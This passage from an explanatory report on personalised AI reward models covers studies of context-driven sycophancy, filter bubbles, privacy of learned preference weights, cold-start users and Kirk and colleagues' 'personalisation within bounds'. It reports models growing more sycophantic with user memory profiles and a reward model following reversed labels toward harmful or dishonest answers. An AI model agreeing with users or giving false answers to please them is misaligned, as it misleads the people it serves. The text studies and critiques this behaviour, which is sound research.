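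Agreement sycophancy usually increased with context, though the effect varied by model and type of context. Memory profiles, which summarise what a system has learned about a user, had the largest effect, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more sycophantic even with synthetic context that came from no real user, so some of the change may come from having a long conversation in the prompt rather than from information about the user. Perspective sycophancy increased only when the model could accurately infer the user's views.

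A study of 38 people can't establish how common these effects are, and it tested context in the prompt, not rewards learned from choices. Developers of personalised systems should still make the comparison it identifies, asking the same factual and interpersonal questions with and without a user's profile and checking whether the substance of the advice changes along with its style.

### Existing views, privacy and new users

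A system that learns which political or moral answers someone prefers can keep supplying them. The person then sees fewer objections to their views, and their approval becomes further evidence that the system has learned their preferences correctly. PRISM's raters disagreed most about contested subjects, so a personalised reward differs most from a pooled one on those subjects.

A system can settle on the wrong preference for a user, even when the preference is harmless. After two choices of D, the system in the earlier example is 95% sure that the user likes detail, so it is wrong about one such user in 20. If it then shows that person only detailed answers, it never collects the choice that would reveal the error. Occasionally offering a short answer would help, and would also detect changes in taste.

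Neither variational preference learning nor *LoRe* asks for personal information, but both produce a compact description of each user. Weights learned from someone's choices about religion or medicine could reveal beliefs or an illness they never stated. Wang and colleagues warn that making the components easier to interpret may increase this risk, because anyone who obtains the weights could also understand them. *LoRe*'s design offers a partial remedy. Once the basis rewards are fixed, fitting a new user's weights requires only that user's comparisons, so an app could do it on the user's own device. None of these studies tested this approach.

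New users have no history to learn from, and personalising too early can be worse than not personalising. With one example, Hong and colleagues' model was almost 10 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model, and it needed 64 examples to overtake it. A developer could start with the pooled reward and shift towards the personal one as evidence accumulates, or ask new users a few well-chosen questions.

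### Personalisation within bounds

In *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues propose letting users adjust a model only inside limits they can't change. National or international rules set the outer limits, the organisation that provides the model adds its own, and users personalise whatever remains. Under this scheme, users could choose between S and D but couldn't train the system to tell them that wine helps them sleep.

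A developer can enforce the limit with a penalty or a filter, but the personal reward can outweigh a penalty. If agreeing with the user earns 3 extra points from the personal reward and a penalty for false claims subtracts 2, agreeing still gains a point. A user with stronger tastes would need a larger penalty. A filter avoids this trade-off. With best-of-n, the system can first discard every answer that makes a false claim, then use the personal reward to choose among the rest. Someone who likes short, friendly answers would get a short, friendly correction.

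Kirk and colleagues offer a taxonomy of risks and a policy framework, but they don't test whether bounds work. The experiments provide better evidence that bounds are needed, because the reward model that followed reversed labels did so even when the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. A system that learns preferences well therefore won't necessarily stop at an acceptable limit. None of the accuracy tests described here measured whether a fixed bound still holds after personalisation. A direct test would give the system users who consistently reward false or dangerous answers, and check whether it adapts to their preferred length and tone while still refusing to give such answers.

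A filter, like a penalty for sycophancy, still depends on detecting false claims. The bounds also apply to everyone, so whoever sets them has to combine the views of people who disagree about what they should be.
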